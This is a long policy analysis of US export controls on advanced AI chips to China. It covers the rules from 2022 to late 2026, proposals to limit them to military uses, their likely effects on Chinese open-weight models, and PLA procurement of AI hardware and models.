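# Limiting AI Chip Export Controls to Military Uses: Likely Effects on Open Models

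## What the chip controls cover and what an open model is

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The requirement covers the whole country, so a video-streaming firm there needs the same licence as a missile designer. For most of that time, the government has reviewed applications with a presumption of refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, has revised the controls repeatedly, usually to widen them.

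Some companies and analysts want to narrow the export controls on AI chips. The strictest version, a military-only rule, would let advanced chips go to China freely except for military or military-intelligence uses and users. The change would matter beyond defence policy because Chinese labs publish many of the strongest AI models that anyone can download, and developers around the world build on them. With more chips, the labs might release better free models, or they might stop giving models away once they could sell access at scale. Or very little might change, because the labs already get computing power by other routes. To judge which is most likely, readers need some knowledge of what the chips do, what a lab gives up when it publishes a model, and what the rules currently require.

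### Why the models need so many chips

A modern language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that start out random. During training, the developer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, over trillions of tokens. Inference is running the finished model for users.

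Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of multiplications at once, became the standard hardware for both. Nvidia, an American company, makes by far the most widely used GPUs.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, and a training run might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need about 480 years, and two thousand would need about three months if they could exchange results fast enough. They have to exchange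 results because each adjustment to the weights depends on work spread across all the chips. Labs therefore want many chips in one place with very fast connections between them.

Inference takes less computation per use than training, about two operations per parameter for each token the model generates. But a popular service generates tokens around the clock, and models that reason at length before answering generate a great many. Memory is also a constraint. At 16 bits each, 100 billion weights fill 200 gigabytes, while the standard H100 holds 80, so running one copy of this model takes at least three chips.

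The line between training and inference is also blurry. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights towards whatever succeeded. Most of the work in that loop is inference. A rule that allowed one and forbade the other would be hard to apply, because it is hard to tell from a chip's activity which of the two it is being used for.

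### What publishing the weights does

An open-weight model is one whose developer puts the trained weights online for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", which slightly overstates their openness, since the developer usually withholds the training data and often much of the training code.

Whoever has the file can run the model on their own machines without paying or informing the developer. They can train it further on their own data and, with modest effort, train away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. They can sell access to it if the licence permits. They can also use its outputs to train another model, which is called distillation. The licence may forbid some of this, but the developer has no technical means of preventing it.

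The developer also cannot take the model back. Deleting the download page does not remove existing copies, and a developer who finds a flaw can fix it only in a new version, which nobody has to install. By contrast, a company that keeps its weights closed and serves the model over the internet can watch for abuse and cut a customer off.

Chip export rules cannot restrict the use of a model that has already been published. A software firm in Ohio can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips whatever BIS decides about chip sales to China. The rules can only affect future models, by changing how much computing power (compute) labs have to develop them. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can use that model, but they would still need their own cluster of chips to train its successor.

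### How the rules measure a chip

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × *b*

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can theoretically perform each second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because each step contains two operations, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers involved. Chip makers' published speeds already count both operations, so in practice one multiplies the published speed by the bit length. For the H100:

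989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. The H100 does twice as many operations a second at 8 bits as at 16, so its TPP is the same at both. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Only "dense" operations are included. Nvidia's headline speeds are often twice the dense speeds because they assume that half the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip.

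BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. This stops manufacturers from avoiding the limit by selling several small, fast chips instead of one big one. Neither measure accounts for how much memory a chip has or how quickly the chip can read that memory, though Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that both matter a good deal for AI.

### Three ways to write a control

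BIS can control exports of an item to particular countries. It defines the item by its technical properties, lists the countries, and requires a licence to export the item to anyone there. An exporter can tell whether it needs a licence from the item's specifications and the recipient's address. When the list includes China, this is a country-wide control.

An end-user control restricts exports to particular customers. BIS may name these organisations one by one, as in its Entity List, or describe a class of them, such as every company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. An end-use control restricts exports for particular purposes, such as building a supercomputer or designing a weapon. Both require exporters to find out things about the buyer that the buyer may prefer to hide.

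BIS has written its licence requirement for selling advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China in two ways, and the change shows how much the drafting matters. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* recounts that BIS first wrote it in 2023 as an end-user control, which an exporter broke only if it had "knowledge" of who the customer's parent was. In January 2025 BIS moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the part of the regulations that controls items by destination. Liability there is strict, so an exporter that ships without a licence breaks the rule whether it knew or not. This left the government with one less thing to prove for the same chips and customers. A military-only rule would do the opposite, because it would depend entirely on who the buyer is and what it intends to do.

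The current system combines all of these methods. To sell Nvidia's H200 to a buyer in China, a company must show that the chip falls below set performance limits (item), apply for a license because the destination is China (country), document how the buyer will screen its customers (end user), and certify that the sale does not breach the separate bans on military and other uses (end use).

### The rules from 2022 to mid-2026

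The October 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800, in today's units, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 and was covered, as was the H100. The same package restricted chipmaking equipment and supplies for Chinese supercomputers, so it included end-use controls from the start. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the same chips with slower connections. Nvidia could legally sell them to China for about a year.

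In October 2023 BIS closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November. The rule dropped the connection-speed condition. It put a chip in the strictest class if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. A band of somewhat weaker chips below that also needed a licence. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that BIS also extended the licence requirement to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), plus Macau, and to companies headquartered in those places, wherever they take delivery. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) lists China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan among the embargoed countries, though China is the one that matters for AI chips. Nvidia designed another compliant chip, the H20,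 with a TPP of roughly 2,400.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Its main addition for AI was a control on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. China's own chip designers need this memory as much as Nvidia does, so the rule restricted making AI chips as well as buying them. "Direct product" refers to the legal basis for applying the controls outside the US, which claims authority over certain goods made abroad if US technology went into making them. This is how the controls can cover Nvidia's leading chips, which are made in Taiwan.

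In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was by far the most ambitious of the series, requiring a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. A summary on the legal news site JD Supra lists 17 partners eligible for one of the broader exceptions, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan.

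The AI Diffusion Rule, the broadest rule BIS has written for AI, also controlled models for the first time. A new entry on the control list, 4E091, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, so it didn't cover open-weight models, whether Chinese or American. US export law generally doesn't restrict published information, and there would be little point in requiring a licence to export a file that anyone abroad can download.

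Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That month the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule and not enforce it. The replacement took a year and a half. Until then the rule stayed in the regulations unenforced, which left exporters unsure about older requirements that BIS had moved into it.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the controls on China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to a list of conditions, for the H200 and weaker chips, defined as those with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters still needed a licence, but the change was large on paper. Del Sozzo and colleagues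 calculate that Nvidia's best chip, the B300, had 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip Nvidia could previously sell to China, but 3.54 times that of the H200.

By May it was unclear whether the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had lapsed with the unenforced rule. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies might have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's newest chips without licences. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which states that the requirement dates from November 2023 and had applied all along. BIS allowed bona fide data centre operators to go on using the chips they had "until further notice".

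### The November 2026 rule

All of these rules governed who could receive a chip, but they did much less to restrict who could use one. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese lab that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in another country and send its training job there, as long as the owner of the chips was not a Chinese company.

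The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targets this arrangement. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which means it applies while BIS collects comments, until 19 January 2027. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official term. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to a company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Johnson describes the restriction as covering data centres *in* embargoed countries, but the rule's text says "wherever located", and the rule is aimed at centres outside those countries.

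"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. Using the H100's figure from above:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

So a data centre can provide a Chinese customer with about 760 H100s before the rule applies. The limit is about 2,400 for the older A100 and only about 210 for the B300, so the number of chips allowed falls as the chips improve. The 100-billion-parameter training run described earlier would take between seven and eight months on 760 H100s. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the Chinese lab DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, for its well-known models. The limit is therefore well below the size of cluster that a serious Chinese lab was already using some years ago, though small firms and university groups can mostly stay under it.

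BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres" to stop customers from getting round the rule by renting, say, 700 chips in each of ten buildings. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the term covers sites whose networks let them pool their hardware, spread work among themselves and keep copies of the same data, so that they run as one. A purely digital connection is enough. Centres with no such links appear to count separately. Using unlinked centres would be of limited use for training a large model, since the chips have to exchange results constantly. It could be more useful for inference, where separate copies of a finished model can serve different users without communicating. However, an operator that shifted traffic between the sites to even out the load would probably have linked them.

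The rule also applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre buys chips for a permitted purpose and later starts serving a Chinese customer above the threshold, whoever makes that change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server. Export rules normally ignore a small share of American content in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster notes that this allowance does not apply here. BIS will review licence applications case by case, which is less strict than a presumption of denial.

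Data centres that were already providing this much computing power when BIS published the rule have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts only one purpose, commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users of shopping sites and social media. The exemption does not cover a shopping site's chatbot. BIS says it exempted recommender systems because they do not pose the same threat to national security.

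The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classes the new requirement as an end-use control, but whether it applies depends mostly on the customer's home country. BIS justifies the requirement on military grounds, warning of models that could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Yet proving that a model is for a civilian use, such as tutoring schoolchildren, does not exempt a Chinese customer, though it might help the data centre's licence application. The current policy treats large-scale AI computing as a military concern in itself when a company from an embargoed country controls it. Supporters of a military-only rule dispute that premise.

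A separate part of the rule is an ordinary control by item and country, which now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, in which chips end up with someone other than the declared buyer. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, so an American cloud company can still build there without a licence, while a local competitor cannot. BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted places to have foreign factories make advanced chips for them.

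The November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 22 months after its publication. It kept the worldwide reach of the direct-product rule for advanced computing, as well as an exception for chip manufacturing. It removed the worldwide licence requirement and entry 4E091, the control on closed model weights.

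## Proposals to limit the controls to military uses

The United States restricted exports to China's armed forces before it restricted AI chips, and those older rules are still in force. BIS could in principle create a military-only rule by deleting the country-wide requirement and leaving the other rules unchanged. The effect would depend on how the older rules define "military", which goods they cover, and how much an exporter has to know for them to apply.

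### The military rules already in force

The main military-use rule is section 744.21 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule titled *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. An exporter needs a licence to send certain listed goods to China if it has "knowledge" that the goods are intended, even in part, for a military end use or a military end user. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by deliberately not asking how the goods will be used. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial.

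A military end use means building an item into military equipment, or using it to support the development, production, operation or repair of such equipment. Using a chip to run simulations for designing a missile therefore counts, even if the chip never goes inside the missile.

The definition of "military end user" covers the army, navy, air force, marines and coast guard. It also covers the national guard, the national police, government intelligence organisations, and any organisation whose work is meant to support a military end use. A "military-only" rule that kept this definition would already cover much state surveillance, though perhaps not the private firms that supply it.

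BIS publishes a Military End-User List of organisations that meet the definition. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which organisations to list. The list does not cover every military user inside China, so exporters must identify unlisted ones themselves. For Chinese military users in other countries the list is complete, so a company in Singapore that supplies the Chinese army counts as a military end user only if it is listed.

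The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a separate section for military intelligence, 744.22, in January 2021. That section, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, requires a licence for any item subject to US export rules, however ordinary. The Entity List usually requires a licence for everything that the organisations on it buy, and it includes organisations that don't make arms. In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu, a commercial Chinese lab that publishes open-weight models, on the ground that it helps China's military modernisation.

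Section 744.21, the older military rule, would leave a gap if BIS relied on it alone. It applies only to a fixed list of goods, which CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* reproduces as it stood in August 2026. The list includes 3A991, the entry for ordinary electronics, but omits 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips. The omission does no harm at present, because a chip in 3A090 needs a licence for China anyway. But if BIS cancelled the China-wide requirement and changed nothing else, section 744.21 would restrict sales of less advanced chips to the Chinese army but not sales of the most advanced ones. Only the military-intelligence rule and the Entity List would still restrict those. BIS could fix this with a one-line change, and presumably would, but a proposal to go back to the military rules is incomplete without it.

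### Why BIS went further in 2022

The purpose of the controls was wider than military uses from the start. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the October 2022 rule, it said China's armed forces were using advanced computing to speed up planning and logistics, run autonomous systems, and improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also said the Chinese government was using AI to monitor its citizens.

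BIS justified requiring licences for civilian buyers, such as video-streaming firms, by citing military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and industry and the defence sector. BIS argued that the policy makes it harder to tell which goods are for restricted uses, and so weakens any control that depends on what the exporter knows. It therefore required a licence "even when the precise end use of such items cannot be determined".

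BIS made this argument about chipmaking rather than AI chips, but it seems at least as strong for the chips. An etching machine stays in a factory and does one thing, while the same GPU can train a chatbot and then run a missile simulation, and the invoice would not show which. Chinese military purchasing records give some idea of how often civilian suppliers serve the armed forces.

The United States has sorted civilian from military buyers before. Until 2020, a licence exception called CIV ("civil end users") let exporters send certain controlled goods to civilian buyers in countries including China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the exception that June, as it records in *The Export Administration Regulations; Editorial Revisions, Clarifications, and Corrections*. In July 2024, BIS proposed wider military rules in *End-Use and End-User Based Export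 Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), which would have added a new category of "military-production activities" and restricted what Americans may do to help foreign military and intelligence bodies. A military-only rule for chips would reverse the direction of policy since 2020.

### What the critics ask for

No prominent critic of the controls has proposed the strict version in a form that BIS could adopt, though several say things that sound like it.

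Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, comes nearest to proposing this limit. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) argues that Washington should narrow export controls to "genuine military and CBRNE threats, not all advanced technology". CBRNE usually stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive, but Graylin uses the C for "cyber". Including cyber threats is a large addition, because the best general-purpose models are now good at finding security holes, so a strict official could call almost any leading lab a cyber threat. Graylin also accepts that some controls might gain time in a war.

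In an earlier interview, WIRED's *Why ‘Beating China’ in AI Brings Its Own Risks* (January 2025), Graylin and the technology consultant Paul Triolo criticise the idea of an AI race and recommend cooperation on safety and standards. Graylin says officials have struggled to name the military applications that worry them, but he does not propose limiting the controls to military uses.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes a similar proposal, but only for chips. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from May 2025, supports keeping advanced AI chips out of China's military systems but calls cutting American firms off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Its immediate complaint is the new restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip, and it does not say whether Nvidia's best chips should also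 be sold to China. It supports keeping the controls on chipmaking equipment, which apply to Chinese civilian factories, arguing that equipment is easier to control than chips.

In *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, Jason Hsu, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, would instead concentrate the controls on advanced training systems, very large computing clusters, and "sensitive military, surveillance or intelligence applications". Only the last of these depends on use. A civilian lab with a big enough cluster would face restrictions because of the cluster's size, and the November 2026 rule on remote access works in a similar way. Hsu doesn't say how big a "very large" cluster is.

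In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo mostly wants to change which chips count as advanced. He sets out three options: ban all advanced AI hardware, keep the existing thresholds, or adopt a "sliding scale" that rises as the industry advances. He prefers the sliding scale, with guardrails and regular review by a technical panel. He suggests setting the line at Rubin, the Nvidia generation due in late 2026, or even Feynman, due in 2028. Everything below the line could then go to China, including the Blackwell chips that American labs were installing when he wrote. He would also lift the controls on memory and stop devoting enforcement effort to older chips such as the A100. His essay does not set out a military exclusion, but a ceiling like this could be combined with a ban on military buyers. That would probably be the effect of his proposal, since he does not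 ask BIS to repeal the existing military rules.

Two other works are often counted in favor of narrower controls, though neither says where the line should be. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* asks for controls "limited strictly to clear security threats", which leaves open the disputed question of what counts as a clear security threat. Jon Bateman's *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”* (2022) is much more careful, but the Carnegie Endowment published it six months before the chip controls existed. Bateman describes three camps, "restrictionist", "cooperationist" and "centrist", and joins the centrists. He wants a few precise restrictions where China is close to a lasting and strategically important advantage, with most of the effort going into American research and industry. Keeping a military edge is only one of his nine policy objectives, which also include limiting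 espionage, repression and unfair trade. He considered semiconductors one of the few technologies strategic enough for strong controls.

Nvidia has not asked for a military-only rule either, at least in its latest formal statement. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, its chief executive said that the world's AI should run on American technology, that America should get the most advanced chips first and in the greatest number, and that open models are important to America's freedom to innovate. The first two principles suggest selling China older chips, or fewer of them, which is closer to a sliding scale than to a rule based on whether the buyer is military.

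### Whether China's civilian AI is a fair target

The debate mixes up two questions: whether anyone can tell military from civilian computing in China, and whether the United States should try to hold back China's civilian AI industry at all. People who disagree about the second question would still disagree about a military-only rule even if BIS could perfectly check how every chip was used.

On separating military from civilian uses, Triolo thinks officials make far too much of military-civil fusion. He points out that all militaries try to use civilian technology, and that China's leading AI companies are private firms with overwhelmingly civilian customers. He says there is no evidence that any military has gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model. Graylin adds that armed forces need models they have tested, certified and built into their systems, which may matter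 more than having the newest one. This is reasonable, but if an older model is good enough for an army, the army can probably download one, and a military-only chip rule would then not deny it much.

Supporters of the controls think the military stakes are too high to rely on separating military buyers from civilian ones. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch called the decision "a disaster" in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. He noted that under the administration's own AI plan, AI is essential to American military power. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that security experts and former officials of the first Trump administration protested an earlier loosening in a letter, calling it "a strategic misstep".

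The fullest recent defence of country-wide controls, however, is mostly about commerce. It is an essay that responds to Triolo by name and was published by the Asia Society, which also published his. Its central claim is that Chinese labs have built good models with relatively few chips, but serving those models to the world takes an enormous amount of inference. After Zhipu released a popular open-weight model, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it had to cut new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their previous daily level. On this view, exporting the H200 is still a concern even though the chip is a generation old, because labs that want to serve customers from the Gulf to Latin America need many decent chips more than they need the best ones.

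The essay's argument barely concerns the People's Liberation Army, and even a perfectly enforced military-only rule would allow the sales the essay opposes. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) also worries about the spread of Chinese models, and told the government that open models offer a way around the export controls. Publishing a model doesn't give a lab more chips, but it lets customers run the model on their own chips, so the lab can gain users around the world without the computing power to serve them.

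It is debatable whether export law is meant to be used to preserve American technological dominance. In 2022, BIS justified the controls on military and human rights grounds. Triolo cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, for the view that export controls were not designed to preserve that dominance. Bateman notes that the law requires a national security justification, but that "national security" might conceivably have an economic component. Officials have a lot of discretion here.

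The two sides also disagree about how the controls have affected China's progress in chips. ITIF argues that the controls gave Chinese firms both a reason and a market to replace American suppliers, and points to the steady improvement of Huawei's Ascend chips. The Asia Society essay replies that Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency since 2014 and would have done so anyway. It estimates that the most advanced process at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, costs 40% to 50% more than the equivalent at TSMC in Taiwan and has about a third of the yield. Both could be right, because the controls may have strengthened China's determination while leaving it with worse chips for some years. A related argument holds that controls can only delay China, but people disagree about whether the delay is especially valuable now or not worth the drawbacks.

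One drawback of the chip controls is retaliation. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which American missiles need. Triolo suggests that Beijing is arguably trying to target military users, and quotes a senior trade official objecting to Chinese rare earths coming back in missile guidance systems. If so, China is attempting its own military-only control on the United States, and will have to distinguish magnets meant for missiles from those meant for civilian products.

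Members of both parties in Congress oppose selling advanced chips to China. At the December hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that if such chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). He objected to Chinese developers renting chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their models, and did not limit the complaint to military developers. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had never met an American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. A supporter of a military-only rule could agree with that statement, but she was attacking Nvidia's sales to China in general and evidently did not think such sales could be safe.

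Members of both parties have also backed bills that would tighten the rules. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to report their location, so that officials would not have to rely on paperwork. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill with bipartisan support, according to the Asia Society essay. American Action Forum says the GAIN AI Act would require chipmakers to certify that no American buyer is waiting for their advanced chips before they could get a licence to export them.

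### Who would gain

Nvidia would be the most obvious winner from a narrower rule. China accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue and 24% of AMD's in 2024, according to American Action Forum. ITIF reports that Nvidia put the cost of the 2025 restriction on the H20 at $5.5 billion. Some of the independent critics also have ties to business. Triolo is a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, and Graylin spent his career helping American multinationals in China. The Asia Society essay's phrase "industry-aligned analysts and consultants" probably refers to people like them.

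Some opponents of narrower controls have financial interests too. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and compete with cheap Chinese open-weight models. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) says that Chinese models offer 90% of the capabilities of an American one at a lower price, and that American companies want Washington to regulate distillation from their models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that DeepSeek's success is a reason to keep or strengthen the chip controls, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. His stated reasons concern national security, but Anthropic would also benefit commercially if a rival had fewer chips. Defence contractors also benefit from the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Palantir and Scale AI pressing for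 a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China while winning large Pentagon contracts.

Huawei may gain more from the present controls than any American company, since they keep its strongest competitor out of its home market. Chinese labs would gain from narrower controls. Ignoring everyone with a financial interest would leave few people to listen to, so it seems better to judge their arguments on the merits and be a little more careful with claims that only they can check.

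### A sale of 10,000 chips

Suppose a commercial Chinese lab wants to buy 10,000 H200s for a data centre in China. It publishes the weights of its models, has no known military contracts and is on none of the lists. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so the order comes to about 158 million TPP:

10,000 × 15,800 = 158,000,000

That is 13 times the amount a data centre abroad may now provide to a Chinese company before the remote-access rule applies. With these chips, the lab could finish the 100-billion-parameter training run described earlier in about two and a half weeks if it ran them at 40% of peak performance. The same number of B300s would have 3.54 times the TPP, as much as 35,400 H200s.

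Under the current rules, the seller needs a licence for the H200s, and BIS would review the application case by case. Triolo thought Beijing would not let Chinese companies meet some of the conditions, such as revealing their customers. The B300 is above the performance limit for case-by-case review, so BIS would presume denial. If the lab rented the 10,000 chips in Malaysia instead, the November 2026 rule would require a licence there too.

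| Rule | 10,000 H200s | 10,000 B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Licence needed, case-by-case review | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Strict military-only rule | No licence, unless the seller knows of a military use or user | The same |
| Graylin | Free, unless the lab poses a military or CBRNE threat | The same |
| ITIF | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Hsu | Probably allowed, since he welcomed H200 sales | Probably restricted, as an advanced training system |
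| Triolo | Allowed, with guardrails | Allowed, with guardrails, if the line is at Rubin |

American Action Forum, Bateman and Nvidia do not give tests precise enough to decide the case. The GAIN AI Act could stop either sale if an American customer wanted the chips, a reason unrelated to China.

The table shows that critics of the controls want very different policies. Triolo's sliding scale or a strict military-only rule would allow exports of the B300s, while Hsu's approach might allow only exports that BIS can already license.

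The outcome also depends heavily on who the buyer is. If the lab were Zhipu, the Entity List would require a licence under any of these rules, unless BIS also took Zhipu off the list. Alibaba, which publishes the popular Qwen models, is a harder case. Triolo recounts that the Defense Department has asserted that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are associated with China's military, and that in February 2026 it took down an updated list of such companies after pressure from the White House. If BIS adopted that view of Alibaba, a military-only rule could still cover one of the most important publishers of open models. Otherwise, Alibaba could buy as many B300s as Nvidia would sell it. The rule's effect on open models would therefore depend less on its wording than on a few decisions about particular companies, which a later administration could reverse.

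If the lab agreed a year after the sale to run simulations for a naval research institute on the same chips, it would need a licence. US export law treats a change of use within a country as a new transfer. But BIS could enforce this only if it found out about the change, and the chips would already be in China.

Instead of signing a contract, the navy could download the lab's latest model and run it on its own machines. The civilian chips would then have contributed to military AI without any soldier using them. It would be hard to call this a military end use of the chips, since the lab published the model for everybody. Neither the present rules nor any of the proposals would stop the download, so export controls have to act earlier, as Joe Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A country-wide chip rule at least limits how good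 the next model is. A military-only rule removes that limit for any lab that counts as civilian, which harms American security if one thinks open Chinese models are militarily useful. However, the navy can also download American open models.

### What a narrower rule could change

A narrower rule would most directly affect how much computing power Chinese labs get. It would let them buy more chips, but they might not buy them. Graylin notes that Beijing requires companies to get approval before buying H200s, and that remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested Nvidia had sold none by the spring of 2026. Nvidia also has other customers for its limited output. Some of the new chips would only replace ones that the labs already rent abroad or get from smugglers, so the net gain could be much smaller than the number of chips sold.

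Graylin assumes that Chinese labs would keep publishing their weights, and that American companies would benefit because published Chinese advances flow quickly into American products. But a shortage of inference chips gives labs a reason to publish, since users run open models on their own hardware. A lab with enough chips to serve users worldwide might prefer to charge for access. The Chinese government also influences whether labs publish, and the think tank CNAS (2026) reports that Beijing has announced draft export controls of its own that may signal a move away from open weights.

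A narrower rule could also affect whose chips and software developers use, in China and elsewhere. Labs tune their models to particular hardware, and most Chinese models are designed for Nvidia's chips and CUDA, the software used to program those chips. According to Triolo, Huang and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued for selling China less advanced chips partly to keep its developers on American technology. If Chinese labs switch to Huawei's chips, the models they publish may come to run best on that hardware, which would give a company in Brazil or Indonesia that builds on those models a reason to buy Huawei's chips too. The Asia Society essay predicts nearly the opposite, that every Nvidia chip sold to a Chinese lab frees a Huawei chip for export.

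## Chinese military purchasing records and the difficulty of checking end use

A military-only rule works only if exporters and officials can tell military buyers from civilian ones, at the time of sale and for years afterwards. The best public evidence on whether they can comes from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which advertises online for many of the things it wants to buy.

### What the army asks for

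Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collect these advertisements. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes more than 9,000 requests for proposals, in which the PLA set out what it wanted and invited companies to bid, published in 2023 and 2024. The team used keyword searches and a language model to pick the AI-related requests out of a larger collection. They translated the requests with a language model and read a large subset themselves, consulting the original Chinese for those about command, intelligence and targeting.

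The researchers defined "AI-related" broadly, including virtual-reality equipment and data management, so the figure of 9,000 is not a count of AI weapons. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick (CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, April 2026), uses documents from the past three years to examine whether American chips help the PLA. McFaul and Bresnick think the chips help in two ways, the more obvious being that the PLA tries to buy them. They found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling,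 presumably of how objects look to radar and heat sensors. Another unit wanted supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips.

The PLA also asks for Chinese models, many of which Chinese labs trained on American chips. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Others wanted DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles, for "psychological attack", and for a cyber range (a practice ground for hackers) capable of "intelligent penetration".

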